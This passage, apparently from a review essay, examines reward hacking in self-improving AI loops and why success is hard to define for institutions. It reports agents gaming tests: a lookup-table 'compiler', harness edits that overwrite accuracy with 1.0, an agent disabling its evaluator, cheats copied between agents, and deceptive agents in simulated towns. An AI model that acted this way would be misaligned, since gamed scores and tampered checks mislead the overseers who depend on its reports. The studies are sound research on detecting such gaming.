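The archive's rules offer less protection. They admit any agent that runs and can still edit code, and they favour high scorers as parents, as in *Hyperagents*. An agent that had disabled its evaluator would therefore be a likely parent. However, its ancestors from before the hack would also stay in the archive, so the loop could still branch from them. The incident is a single case and doesn't show how often this happens.

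### When the visible score outruns the real task

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measures how often agents improved their results on a public set of tasks but not on real tasks that the researchers held back. It covers thousands of runs with three frontier models, in which the agents revised code repeatedly and could see their public results. On KernelBench, where agents write faster code for graphics processors, this happened in 73.8 percent of the optimizations. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest problems, the figure was 46.8 percent. The rate also rose with the length of the search, from 26.4 percent after 10 steps to 57.8 percent after 100.

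The study also had agents stop and criticise their own work, either at random or after a suspicious jump in the score. This cut the rate of hacking on KernelBench by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. It had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench and made hacking more common in some settings.

These rates count every public gain that failed to carry over, so they include plain overfitting as well as exploits. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, tried to measure gaming more precisely. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. Each task came with a written specification and a set of visible tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests then checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining and grouping tables separately, while a hidden test did both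 in one query. The measure is

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

A program that meets the specification should pass both the visible and hidden tests, so Δ, the gap between the two pass rates, should be zero. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests regardless of the model, but their hidden results varied widely. With Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, Δ was about 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search methods. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks of over 25,000 lines. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size is a weak predictor of the gap in any one run (R² = 0.21).

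One agent clearly gamed its tests by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up memorised answers to the test inputs. Many other failures were programs whose features worked separately but not together, which may only show that the agent couldn't build anything better. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which supports this reading. In Pan's Twitter experiments, by contrast, larger models did more damage.

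SpecBench also gives some evidence on how selection affects gaming. One of its search methods, modelled on Karpathy's autoresearch, always keeps the version with the best visible score. With OpenAI's Codex, this method produced the largest gaps, as expected if the loop was keeping versions that only looked good. With another agent, OpenCode, a tree search produced the largest gap instead. Longer searches didn't remove the gap under any method, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

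### Edits that stay in the lineage

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, examined inheritance directly. The harness, called the scaffold in earlier sections, is the code around a model. *Harness tampering* is an edit to this code that breaks a condition the loop's results depend on. In the paper's example, two lines in a long, otherwise useful edit replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves the score.

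The audit classifies each finding by where in the loop the edit acts: running a version, scoring it, choosing between versions, recording results or passing material to the next round. It also notes which of seven conditions the edit violates, such as that a stored result must match what happened or that every required test must be included. An AI auditor went through the published records of five systems.

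| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings still present in the final best agent, on average |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | records don't allow a count |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, findings from the first ten rounds were still present at the end of runs lasting 80 to 100 rounds. The other systems with a traceable lineage ran for at most 20 rounds and accumulated few findings, so run length alone may explain part of the difference in the last column.

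The 73.6 percent for HyperAgents could be well above the share of rounds with reward hacking, because the classification ignores whether an edit raised the score and the auditor sometimes flags harmless edits. Wang and colleagues tested the auditor, GPT-5.6 Luna, on edits they had planted. It found 74.9 percent of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless edits. If a clean round contained ten harmless edits and each carried that risk independently, the auditor would flag at least one of them 48 percent of the time. The true risk is probably lower, because the researchers designed their harmless edits to resemble tampering and most real edits don't.

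Edits wrongly flagged as gaming would also persist through a lineage, since a loop passes on harmless edits too. Despite these doubts, it still holds that edits from the first few rounds can remain for dozens more. These loops have no step for rechecking old changes, so any harmful early edit has a good chance of staying.

### Passing tests without reaching the shelf

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a simulated kitchen robot that accumulated accepted software changes but never managed its main task, putting mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. A single researcher at the National University of Singapore built the system, which used coding agents to improve the robot's software. Each round, the robot attempted its tasks, an evaluator judged every step, and the agents proposed new skills or installed new perception models. A change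 had to pass physical tests in simulation before the robot used it.

After 123 rounds over several weeks, the robot had never succeeded. It sometimes managed a simpler task, placing an object in a sink, but mostly because the object happened to fall in when the robot dropped it. The agents ran on capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6 Astra.

In one skill, the loop learned an error in its evaluator. The evaluator judged whether the arm could reach an object by drawing a sphere around the arm's base. The skill for approaching objects learned to park the robot so that the object was within a millimetre of the sphere's edge, and it did this in hundreds of recorded successes. From there, the arm couldn't reach the object to grasp it, which was the next step. Wang says this isn't reward hacking in the adversarial sense, because the agent followed its instructions and the instructions were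 wrong. It still counts under the outcome-based definitions used here, because the score for reaching rose without any improvement in the robot's reach.

Other failures stemmed more from what the loop carried forward. None of the perception models could identify "the top shelf", so the coding agent wrote geometric rules instead. It added a rule after every new failure without removing any, until the skill had 33 adjustable thresholds in about 3,000 lines. One fix passed every test in round 36, then stopped working as other parts of the system changed. The loop's memory also recorded some requests for new models as failed attempts when nobody had tried them, and the agent later read those records and didn't ask again.

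Not all of the stagnation came from gaming. If a task has m steps and step j succeeds with probability p_j once the robot has reached it, the whole task succeeds with probability

S = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m.

If each of fifteen steps succeeds 80 percent of the time, S is 3.5 percent. Raising one step to 90 percent is a real improvement, but it raises S to only 4.0 percent. The robot rarely reached the later steps, so the loop had little evidence for improving them and spent most of its effort on the first.

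People made 113 repairs to the evaluators, tests and memory, about two for every change the loop accepted. Wang acknowledges that this was one long run, not a controlled experiment, but it is still a useful warning against judging a loop by how many changes pass its tests.

*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a summary by CLAI, a clinical AI group at Harvard, describes how the group's system repeatedly revised its own prompts for detecting symptoms in patients. The share of true cases it found swung between 100 percent and zero from one round to another. The swings were most severe for the rarest symptom, brain fog from long COVID, which 3 percent of patients had. At one point the system was 95 percent accurate without finding a single case. Out of 100 patients, that would mean missing all three with the symptom and wrongly flagging two others.

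When the group added a second agent to monitor and redirect the revisions, the swings got worse. The group succeeded instead by letting the process finish and then having a selector choose the best round. Guo and colleagues similarly found that restoring earlier programs provided much of the benefit. But the selector needs a measure that counts missed patients. If it chose by accuracy, it would pick the version that found no patients over the one that found all three and raised six false alarms.

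### How a cheat spreads between agents

Agents that share a record of past work can copy gaming from it, even if the loop doesn't edit its own code. This matters for any loop that keeps a library of accepted solutions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tests how this happens in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that their design and main analysis were fixed before they ran.

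Each agent got a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which was faulty, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular test inputs. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the faulty test, stop and report the fault, or cheat by making the faulty test pass. In most conditions, agents could open a file showing their teammates' submissions, usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

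| What the agent encountered | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Worked alone, with no record | 7% |
| In a team, with an empty record | 33% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, with an accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so the record doesn't account for all the differences between them. One sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, explains most of the 33 percent cheating rate (133 of 408 agents), so that rate is weak evidence that teams start cheating spontaneously. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents given an empty record without the sentence.

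The 94 and 4 percent figures come from teams whose members produced the record themselves. Some of the difference may be due to the problems, since a problem that leads one agent to cheat probably leads its teammates to cheat too. Vaid avoided this by planting the record. A single accepted cheat then raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9 to 86 percent for the older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and with an accepted cheat in view it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Susceptibility therefore varies between models, though the study included only one from Anthropic.

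For the last row, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat (34 percent) also cheated. That is about the same as the rate with an empty record, so this figure alone doesn't show that seeing a rejected cheat made agents more likely to cheat. Experiments that changed only the label are more informative. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and nearly all copied the same cheat labelled "accepted". When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent.

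An agent might plausibly copy an earlier cheat for two reasons. It may take the "accepted" label as permission, and it can also find in the record a method that works where every honest attempt fails. The label experiments support the first reason, and the copying of rejected cheats supports the second. A loop that stores its best-scoring solutions for later rounds gives agents both reasons. If several planning agents in the settlement shared a file of past plans, the plan for roofed shells would appear there marked as accepted, with instructions for building them.

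Cheating carried over to new problems to some extent. Within a single conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. Clearing the conversation between tasks may therefore remove most of the effect.

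Cheats also spread without any labels. Vaid planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three more rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept it at 12 percent. Timing made a large difference in the team experiments. After a warning about an unlabelled cheat, 20 percent of agents cheated, compared with 82 percent when the same warning was about an accepted cheat.

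Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how gaming spreads than of how often it starts. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an unplanned case at Google DeepMind, where 100 agents worked together on formal proofs of 71 mathematical conjectures. The system put every submission that passed the grader in a library for all the agents to study, so they would also have studied any fake proof that passed. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports a larger episode in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

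### A lineage in which gaming became rarer

The evidence so far suggests that loops accumulate exploits, but the opposite happened in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, a study by the team behind SpecBench at Weco AI. In the system's inner loop, a research agent improves code for a given task, and in the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent. During an eight-day run, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

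The team then tested agents from this lineage on writing faster code for graphics processors, a type of task not used in selection. An agent saw how fast its code ran in isolation, and the researchers measured how much of the speed-up remained when they used the code to train a real model. They counted a result as reward hacking if the code showed a speed-up of more than 2 percent in isolation but kept less than half of that speed-up in training, or crashed there.

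The hacking rate was 55 percent for the starting agent, 39 percent for the version from step 47 and 32 percent for the final one. Weco's own production agent, which people had developed over two years, also scored 39 percent. The selection score did not include the hacking rate.

The most likely explanation is that the outer loop compared versions of the research agent by a private grade, based on data the agent never saw, rather than by the public scores the agent worked from. A version that only produced impressive public scores therefore had no advantage. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the current version on the public score but lost on the private one. SEAL also kept the deciding evidence away from the agent, but its audit only protected good programs, whereas the selection here may have favoured agents with better habits.

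The final agent had also acquired some safeguards. Every request for new code included a reminder that a hidden test would score the result, and asked for solutions that would work in general. This alone could have reduced hacking, and if so, adding the same reminder to the starting agent might also reduce it. A rule against choosing lucky high scores can't explain the drop, because replaying the runs showed that it never changed a choice. The loop also found a scoring script that crashed on every case if one case failed, and repaired it instead of exploiting it. The study doesn't identify which rewrites lowered the rate.

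A third possible explanation is chance. The rates come from 38 combinations of code and model, so the drop from 55 to 32 percent is a difference of about nine combinations, and the lead over the human-designed agent is about three. The rates also cover only one lineage, from the first run. The team completed two more runs, which accepted two and four rewrites, but did not report their hacking rates. The drop from the starting agent is fairly convincing, but the lead over the human-designed agent could easily disappear if the experiment were repeated.

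A single lineage can get better or worse partly because of which change it happened to accept early on, yet repeat runs are uncommon in this field. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies of systems described by their developers as recursively self-improving. Sixty percent tested the result on tasks not used in selection, but only 22 percent independently tested the results of two or more reruns of the whole loop.

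The rising and falling rates are compatible because they compare different things. In the earlier study, hacking rose from 26.4 to 57.8 percent as agents spent longer pursuing a visible score on the same task. The falling rates compare successive agent designs, which the loop had selected using a private grade. A loop passes on whatever its selection rule rewards, so it may pass on better behaviour if exploits can't easily satisfy that rule.

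All these studies could count gaming because they could compare the score with something else, such as speed in real training, hidden tests, or a jar on a shelf. Their percentages don't apply directly to a settlement, where no such result exists, so nobody could calculate an equivalent rate.

A private grade could still help there. If inspectors had counted only houses fit to live in, and the loop had used their count, the first plan for roofed shells would have scored 150, against 154 for ordinary building. The loop would have rejected the plan in season 1, before anything depended on it. But like any hidden check, this one would miss losses the inspectors hadn't thought to look for, and later seasons would build on them.

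## Why success is hard to specify for an institution

An *institution* is a lasting arrangement of rules and roles through which people act together, such as a council, a hospital or the constructed settlement. Its members usually want different things from it, so anyone who scores it has to take a position on questions the members haven't settled. In the settlement, inspectors can count the houses fit to live in because the residents agree on what a house is for. But the residents may still disagree about how many houses the settlement needs and how much nursing it should give up to build them.

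### Wicked problems

The best-known account of this difficulty is *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973). It calls the problems of social policy *wicked*, in contrast to *tame* problems such as an equation or a chess puzzle, and lists ten properties of wicked problems.

A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because describing what is wrong already suggests a remedy. Suppose many roofs in a settlement leak. If the residents blame a shortage of roofers, they will measure hours of maintenance, but if they blame the age of the houses, they will count new houses. If the leaks are mostly in the homes of old people who can no longer climb a ladder, the residents may decide that the problem is one of care, which neither measure covers.

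A wicked problem also has no stopping rule. A chess puzzle ends at checkmate, but planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. The settlement's system could stop after ten seasons, or once H stops rising, but neither would mean the settlement was doing well.

A solution also has no immediate or ultimate test. If the system moves hours from childcare to building, the new houses will be up by autumn, but any harm to the children may take fifteen years to show. By then much else will have changed, and even later effects could reverse the judgment. Rittel and Webber add that planners can try each solution only once, because they can't undo its consequences.

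The main criticism of the idea of wicked problems is that it is too vague to classify problems. *The wicked, wicked problems*, by Arrhenius and Roussos, argues that all social problems are wicked on a broad reading of the ten criteria, and almost none are on a narrow reading. *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, a survey of policy experts, supports the point about the narrow reading, since the experts saw few if any policy problems as having every attribute on the list.

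Arrhenius and Roussos also object to the view of science behind the contrast. They argue that natural scientists face badly defined problems too, and that social scientists can test policies, as Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee did in their field experiments on poverty. In *Problematizing ‘wickedness’*, Turnbull and Hoppe (2019) reject the concept of wickedness and argue that the policy sciences already had better concepts.

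These are good reasons not to treat "wicked" as an explanation. The settlement could run its own field experiment by scheduling evening building work on half its streets and counting how many households still come to the common meals. It would be useful to learn how evening work affects the meals, but the residents would still have to decide how many common meals a house is worth before they could score the result.

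### Four decisions behind one number

To score how well an institution is doing, somebody has to decide which values count, how to weigh them, whose judgement prevails and what period to look at, and settling one of these questions does not settle the others.

Choosing values for the index involves trade-offs as well as making the list long enough. Home visits would find patients whom the system had neglected, but they also intrude on people. If the residents add privacy to the index, it will count a drawback to a safeguard that seemed to have none, and some residents may prefer to leave privacy out.

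Even an agreed list leaves the weights open. Suppose two settlements, East and West, have scores out of 100 on three indicators:

| | Food | Housing | Care | Score with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Score with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 90 | 70 | 40 | 74 | 59 |
| West | 60 | 60 | 90 | 66 | 75 |

East is the healthier settlement if food matters most, but West is healthier if care matters most. With housing's weight fixed at 0.3, the two tie when food has a weight of 0.4 and care 0.3. The ranking can reverse like this only if each settlement is ahead on at least one measure. The three rule sets that the constitution study compared in this way didn't meet that condition, so new weights couldn't reorder them.

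Rescaling a score can also change how much it counts, even when its official weight stays the same. Suppose care scores always fall between 40 and 90, so the system stretches that range to run from 0 to 100. East now scores 0 on care and West scores 100. With the first set of weights, East's total falls to 66 and West's rises to 68, which reverses their ranking.

The residents could vote on the weights, but the result depends on who votes. If 90 residents out of 100 want a weight of 0.1 for care and the 10 who are sick want 0.6, the average is 0.15, which puts East well ahead. If only the sick vote, because they know most about nursing, the weight is 0.6 and West wins easily. The residents also have to decide whether to count children and people who moved away because they couldn't find a house.

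The period over which the index is totalled can matter as much as its weights. Suppose a plan to skip roof repairs adds 10 points to the index in each of the first two years and subtracts 8 in each of the next three. The plan is 20 points ahead after two years but 4 behind after five. If the residents count each year for 10 percent less than the year before, the plan is about 1.4 points ahead after five years. How much to discount the future is another value judgement, and in this case it determines whether the index favours repairing the roofs.

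### What Arrow's theorem does and doesn't prove

A natural way out is to ask each resident to rank the possible plans and then combine the rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no method of doing this satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. If there are at least three options and at least two people, no rule can do all of the following:

- produce a consistent collective ranking, whatever the individual rankings are;
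- put A above B whenever everyone prefers A to B;
- order A and B only by how people rank those two, ignoring other options;
- avoid having a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

Dourado, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, sketches the argument for two people. One resident ranks a food plan first, then a building plan, then a care plan. The other ranks care first, then food, then building. Both prefer food to building, so food must rank above building. They disagree about building and care, so a rule that favours neither resident must rank them equally. Food must therefore rank above care. But the residents also disagree about food and care, so those two plans must rank equally, which is a contradiction. Arrow derives the ties from his weaker conditions by showing that anyone who wins one such dispute outright must win all of them.

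The theorem applies to methods that use only rankings, and rankings don't show how strongly people prefer one plan to another. Suppose the first resident rates food, building and care at 10, 9 and 8, and the second rates them at 2, 0 and 10. Care wins with 18 points, against 12 for food and 9 for building. If the first resident's ratings were 10, 5 and 0 instead, and the second's were 9, 8 and 10, food would win with 19 points, against 13 for building and 10 for care, although both residents would rank the plans as before. Adding ratings avoids Arrow's contradiction because ratings include strength of preference, which his setting excludes.

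Comparing people's scores assumes that one person's 10 means the same as another's. Arrow thought such comparisons had no meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that the economist Amartya Sen disagreed and proposed using comparable measures of welfare or of what people are able to do and be. This seems reasonable for a settlement, where most people would accept that a patient with no nurse is worse off than a neighbour with a smaller kitchen. But Roberts (2006) finds that even when both levels and differences of well-being are comparable, the feasible rules must leave out a range of questions about how well-being is distributed.

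An index can therefore be coherent despite Arrow's theorem. Settlement health, for example, adds up grain and houses, so it always gives a consistent ranking. But that ranking can be wrong, and the residents still need some way to choose the index. If they do so by ranking three or more candidate indices, Arrow's theorem applies to that choice.

### How researchers have scored simulated societies

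Researchers who build artificial societies have to make these decisions too. Zheng, Trott and colleagues chose a single formula for the AI Economist, a system they introduced in 2020. One learning program sets taxes, while simulated workers gather materials, trade, build houses and learn to respond to the taxes. The formula is

welfare = equality × productivity,

where productivity is the workers' total income. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, adjusted to run from 0 to 1. By this score, the learned taxes did 16 percent better than a well-known formula from tax theory.

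Multiplying equality by income is a sensible way to prevent a rich but completely unequal society from scoring well, but it also fixes how much income makup for a loss of equality. A society with equality of 0.8 and an income of 100 scores 80, the same as one with equality of 0.4 and an income of 200. Economic theory doesn't require anyone to consider those two societies equally good. The formula also leaves out how hard people work. Zheng and colleagues tried a second objective that includes effort and gives more weight to the poor, so they evidently didn't regard the first as the only defensible choice.

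Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), by contrast, avoided an overall score in *Emergence World*. They ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten language-model agents that could trade, vote, write, steal and set fire to buildings. Four of the towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth mixed the four models. According to Emergence AI's own account of the study, also titled *Emergence World*, each agent had goals tied to its role, but the environment as a whole had none.

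Akkil and colleagues describe each town with eleven indicators, which they call a deliberately partial scorecard. The towns that ran on Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini lost all their agents. The table gives some results for the other three.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alive at the end | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Crimes | 0 | 683 | 352 |
| Confirmed deceptions | 18 | 5 | 12 |
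| Buildings in common use | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| Declared relationships, as a share of those possible | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Inequality (Gini coefficient) | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Credits given to others, per agent per day | 0.81 | 1.40 | 4.44 |
| New articles in the constitution | 32 | 12 | 15 |

Every town ranked first on at least one measure. The mixed town used its buildings most fully and had the liveliest economy, although seven of its ten agents died. The Claude town had no crime but the most confirmed lies, mostly from agents who falsely told their neighbours they had run out of credits.

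Several of these figures depend on further choices about what to count. Akkil and colleagues left out 11 false statements in the Claude town because they were part of declared experiments. The Claude town had 18 deceptions in 15 days and the Grok town had four in the four days it lasted, so their daily rates are close, at 1.2 and about 1. The crime totals come from Emergence AI's account, but the paper's breakdown of the mixed town adds up to only 237. All the figures come from one representative run per town, so they are better evidence about scorecards than about the models.

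Whether a higher value of an indicator is better or worse can be a matter of judgement. In the Claude town, 98 percent of votes were in favour. Akkil and colleagues treat 55 to 85 percent as healthy and anything higher as rubber-stamping, but a town that settles its differences before voting would also have a high share of votes in favour.

A scorecard describes a society well, and it prevents a good result on one indicator from obscuring seven deaths. But a self-improvement loop also needs a rule for choosing which version to keep. It could accept a change only if no indicator gets worse. Neither the Claude town nor the mixed town is at least as good as the other on every indicator, so under that rule the loop would keep whichever it had first. To choose between them on any other basis, it would need to weight the indicators against each other.

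A benchmark removes disagreement about what counts as success, but institutions can still be hard to rank. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) organised teams of agents like historical governments and measured the share of set tasks they completed. One of the eight arrangements, based on Tang-dynasty China, had an office that could send plans back for revision. It scored highest with one model, at 88.2 percent, and lowest with another, at 27.2 percent. Users can find out which arrangement suits which model through more testing, because everybody agrees on what a completed task is.

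### Two ways for a community to survive

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) shows that even a seemingly uncontroversial goal like survival has at least two meanings. The experiment extends GovSim, an environment in which language-model agents share a resource that they can exhaust. Five agents fish in a lake for up to 12 rounds, and the fish left after each round double in number, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs seven units per round and starves if its catch and savings fall short.

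In the abundant version, the lake can supply 50 units per round indefinitely, and the agents need 35. In the harshest version, it can supply only 28, enough for four agents. Some groups could also write laws as short Python programs, test them in a sandbox and pass them by majority vote. A law could limit catches, redistribute savings or exile a member.

Rehm measured success in two ways. Under the stricter measure, a community is *intact* if it lasts all 12 rounds and nobody starves. The weaker measure only requires that someone is left at the end.

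| Lake | Self-governance | Intact community | Someone survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | no | 52.5% | 72.5% |
| Abundant | yes | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Just enough for five | no | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Just enough for five | yes | 5.0% | 22.5% |
| Too small for five | no | 0.0% | 20.0% |
| Too small for five | yes | 2.5% | 25.0% |

Under abundance, self-governance raised the share of intact communities by 22.5 percentage points but the share with any survivor by only 12.5 points. The 22.5-point increase has a p-value of 0.035, which rises to 0.211 after correction for the six comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance.

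The measure can also count a community as "intact" after it exiles most of its members, because exile doesn't count as starvation. The 2.5 percent in the bottom row is a single run out of 40. In that run, the agents passed a law that removed four of the five members, and the measure counted the one who remained as an intact community.

The same problem affects two changes that helped under scarcity. Letting the agents reason at length before acting and giving the group savings at the start each raised the share of intact communities to 27.5 percent. All eleven successes with longer reasoning involved removing members, while ten of the eleven with savings kept all five members. A loop that selected by this score would rate the two changes equally, though nearly any resident would prefer the second.

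Rehm attributes much of the failure under scarcity to voting. Across all three lakes, laws to exile a named agent were the second most common kind of proposal, but only 1.6 percent passed. He concludes that the agents rejected laws that would have saved the group. That is probably true of some, but many were excessive. In the harshest version, 91 of the 118 exile laws that named their victims would have removed at least two agents at once, when a full lake could have fed four. When Rehm let one agent enact laws without a vote, every exile law took effect, yet only 15 percent of communities stayed intact. These dictators also passed slightly fewer laws overall, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of voting.

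Calling the rejected laws a failure also assumes that the group should have accepted exile. People might rather risk hunger together than expel a neighbour, and neither measure accounts for that preference. But the experiment gives little evidence that the agents held this preference firmly, because small changes to the ballot changed how they voted.

### Learning the goal from votes

If experts can't write the formula, perhaps the people affected can supply it by voting. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). Groups of four people played an online investment game for real money. They started with unequal sums and decided in each round how much to keep and how much to pay into a common fund. The fund grew and was then divided among them according to a set of rules. Each group played under two sets of rules and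 then voted for the one it preferred.

The researchers first trained simulated players to invest and vote as the human players had. They then used reinforcement learning to find the rules that won the most simulated votes, and tested those rules with new groups of people. The winning rules paid players according to the share of their own money they contributed, so a poor player who contributed everything did well. Players who contributed less than about half got almost nothing back. A majority of real players voted for these rules over the standard alternatives, including equal shares and payment in proportion to the amount contributed.

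Democratic AI improves on a formula written by the designers because nobody told the system how to trade off equality against effort, and the final test used people who had taken no part in the training. But the system still maximized a proxy, the share of votes, and during training it maximized a model's prediction of that share. The researchers also chose the players, the options and when the vote took place.

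A game about money also leaves out much of what makes a settlement difficult. All the players want a larger payment, they see the result within the hour, and they can leave afterwards. In a settlement of 1,000, a plan that gives 900 healthy residents slightly more grain and takes the nurses away from 100 sick ones could win by 900 votes to 100. Koster and colleagues recognise this danger, a tyranny of the majority, and don't present their method as a case for government by AI.

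A loop that optimizes for votes could also win them by changing what the ballot shows. Rehm took an exile law from one of his runs and changed only the timing of the removal. The law won votes from 8.3 percent of agents when the removal was immediate and the preview named the victim, and from 54.7 percent when the removal would happen in some later round and the preview named nobody. With the usual one-line summary, two thirds of those voting on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their explanations, so the voters hadn't simply overlooked it.

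In a related test under the harshest scarcity, agents voted on a law to remove themselves. When the prompt included a sentence about duty to the community, 91 percent accepted their own removal, compared with 2.5 percent when the sentence told them to act in their own interest. Wording may sway people much less than it swayed these models. But if the settlement's system writes the summaries of its own plans, the plans could win more votes without getting any better, which would be reward hacking with approval as the proxy. The residents should at least have someone else write the ballot.

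### A purpose in place of a target

A more radical reply, proposed in *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026), is to give agents a *purpose* instead of a goal. A purpose specifies a practice to carry on well rather than an outcome to reach. An agent whose purpose is to advance its field can count a negative result, a narrower claim or a reasoned decision to stop as good work.

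As a test, they asked one group of agents to prove better bounds on the Ramsey number R(5,5), which is famously hard to determine, using proofs short enough to check by hand. The group found no such proofs, but it didn't invent any either. It reported the best bounds it could verify and where each method got stuck. This is encouraging, but it is one group on one task, with no comparison group given an ordinary goal, and mathematics is where fabrication is easiest to catch.

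The rest depends on procedures. In Research City, the deployed version, about ten thousand agents do machine-learning research. Their leaders compete for computing time by answering calls for proposals, and can decline a call if they give reasons. Three model judges score every proposal, one for method, one for value and one for boldness. The best proposals receive grants, and other agents can apply for money to check the results. A human "mayor" writes the calls and sets the budget but assigns no tasks.

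In the first call, the mayor asked only for better pretraining of language models, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. One lab reported reaching the same quality with about 30 percent less computing by growing a large model out of a smaller trained one. Other labs tested the claim and didn't all agree. None of the papers has had outside review, and Asaria and colleagues haven't yet compared their society with a simpler arrangement with the same computing budget, so it isn't known whether the institutions helped.

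The institution still relies on proxies for success. The panel's scores decide which work happens, and it is hard to tell when those scores are right. The boldness judge scored proposals about 12 points lower than the other two judges on a 100-point scale, either because few proposals were bold or because that judge was too harsh. Reputation depends on successful projects, and Asaria and colleagues leave open whether a careful negative result should count as a success. When the labs had to decide which model was better, they used perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which brought back a numerical target.

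Moving the proxy can still be worthwhile. If the settlement's planners had to submit competing proposals to a panel of residents, a judge could object that a plan would end the common meals, which no formula includes. Planners who honestly reported that a plan had failed wouldn't lose their next grant of labour, whereas the original loop discards anything that doesn't raise H. These advantages depend on who sits on the panel. If the judges were models, the settlement would face the problem Zhou found, where training on a panel's verdicts made wrong answers more convincing.

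Asaria and colleagues also consider a society that improves its own institutions, though they haven't tried it. Calls, invitations and judging instructions are text, so such a society could rewrite all of them, including the definition of good work. It couldn't enlarge the pool of computing time, so they regard the pool as the natural point of human control. The settlement's equivalent is working hours. The residents could let the system plan a fifth of those hours and plan the rest themselves, which would limit the damage from a bad definition of success without anyone having to fix the definition.

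## How people and agents respond when a measure governs them

Even if the residents agreed on an index that had tracked their welfare well for years, it could fail once the system used it to hand out money or labour, because the people being measured would then have a reason to behave differently.

### Clinics that earn money for recoveries

Suppose 200 people in the constructed settlement of 1,000 fall ill each season, half of them mildly and half severely. The clinics have room for 100 patients, and the chance of recovery depends on where a patient stays:

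| | In a clinic | At home |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 90% | 80% |
| Severe illness | 50% | 10% |

At first the clinics admit mostly by need, taking 80 severe cases and 20 mild ones. They record 58 recoveries, and 124 people recover in the whole settlement. At this point, recorded recoveries track total recoveries well. If better nursing raised the clinics' success rate with severe cases to 60 percent, both figures would rise by 8.

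The system therefore starts funding the clinics according to how many recoveries they record. The clinics respond by filling all 100 places with mild cases. Recorded recoveries rise from 58 to 90, but the number of people who get well falls from 124 to 100.

Every recorded recovery is genuine, so an audit of the records would find nothing wrong. The index had worked only because of how the clinics used to choose their patients, and the funding rule changed how they choose them. A self-improvement loop that scored the funding rule by recorded recoveries would keep the rule.

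A better formula would pay each clinic for the difference it makes, by subtracting the patient's chance of recovering at home. A severe case would then earn 0.4 on average and a mild one 0.1, so the clinics would want the severe cases back. But a mild case recorded as severe would earn 0.8, so the residents would need somebody outside the clinics to assess each patient before admission.

### Campbell's law and the Lucas critique

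Campbell's law, which the psychologist Donald Campbell formulated in the 1970s, holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". For example, a hospital judged on patient outcomes might record mild cases as severe, which corrupts the indicator, or turn away severely ill patients, which corrupts the care that the indicator is meant to monitor.

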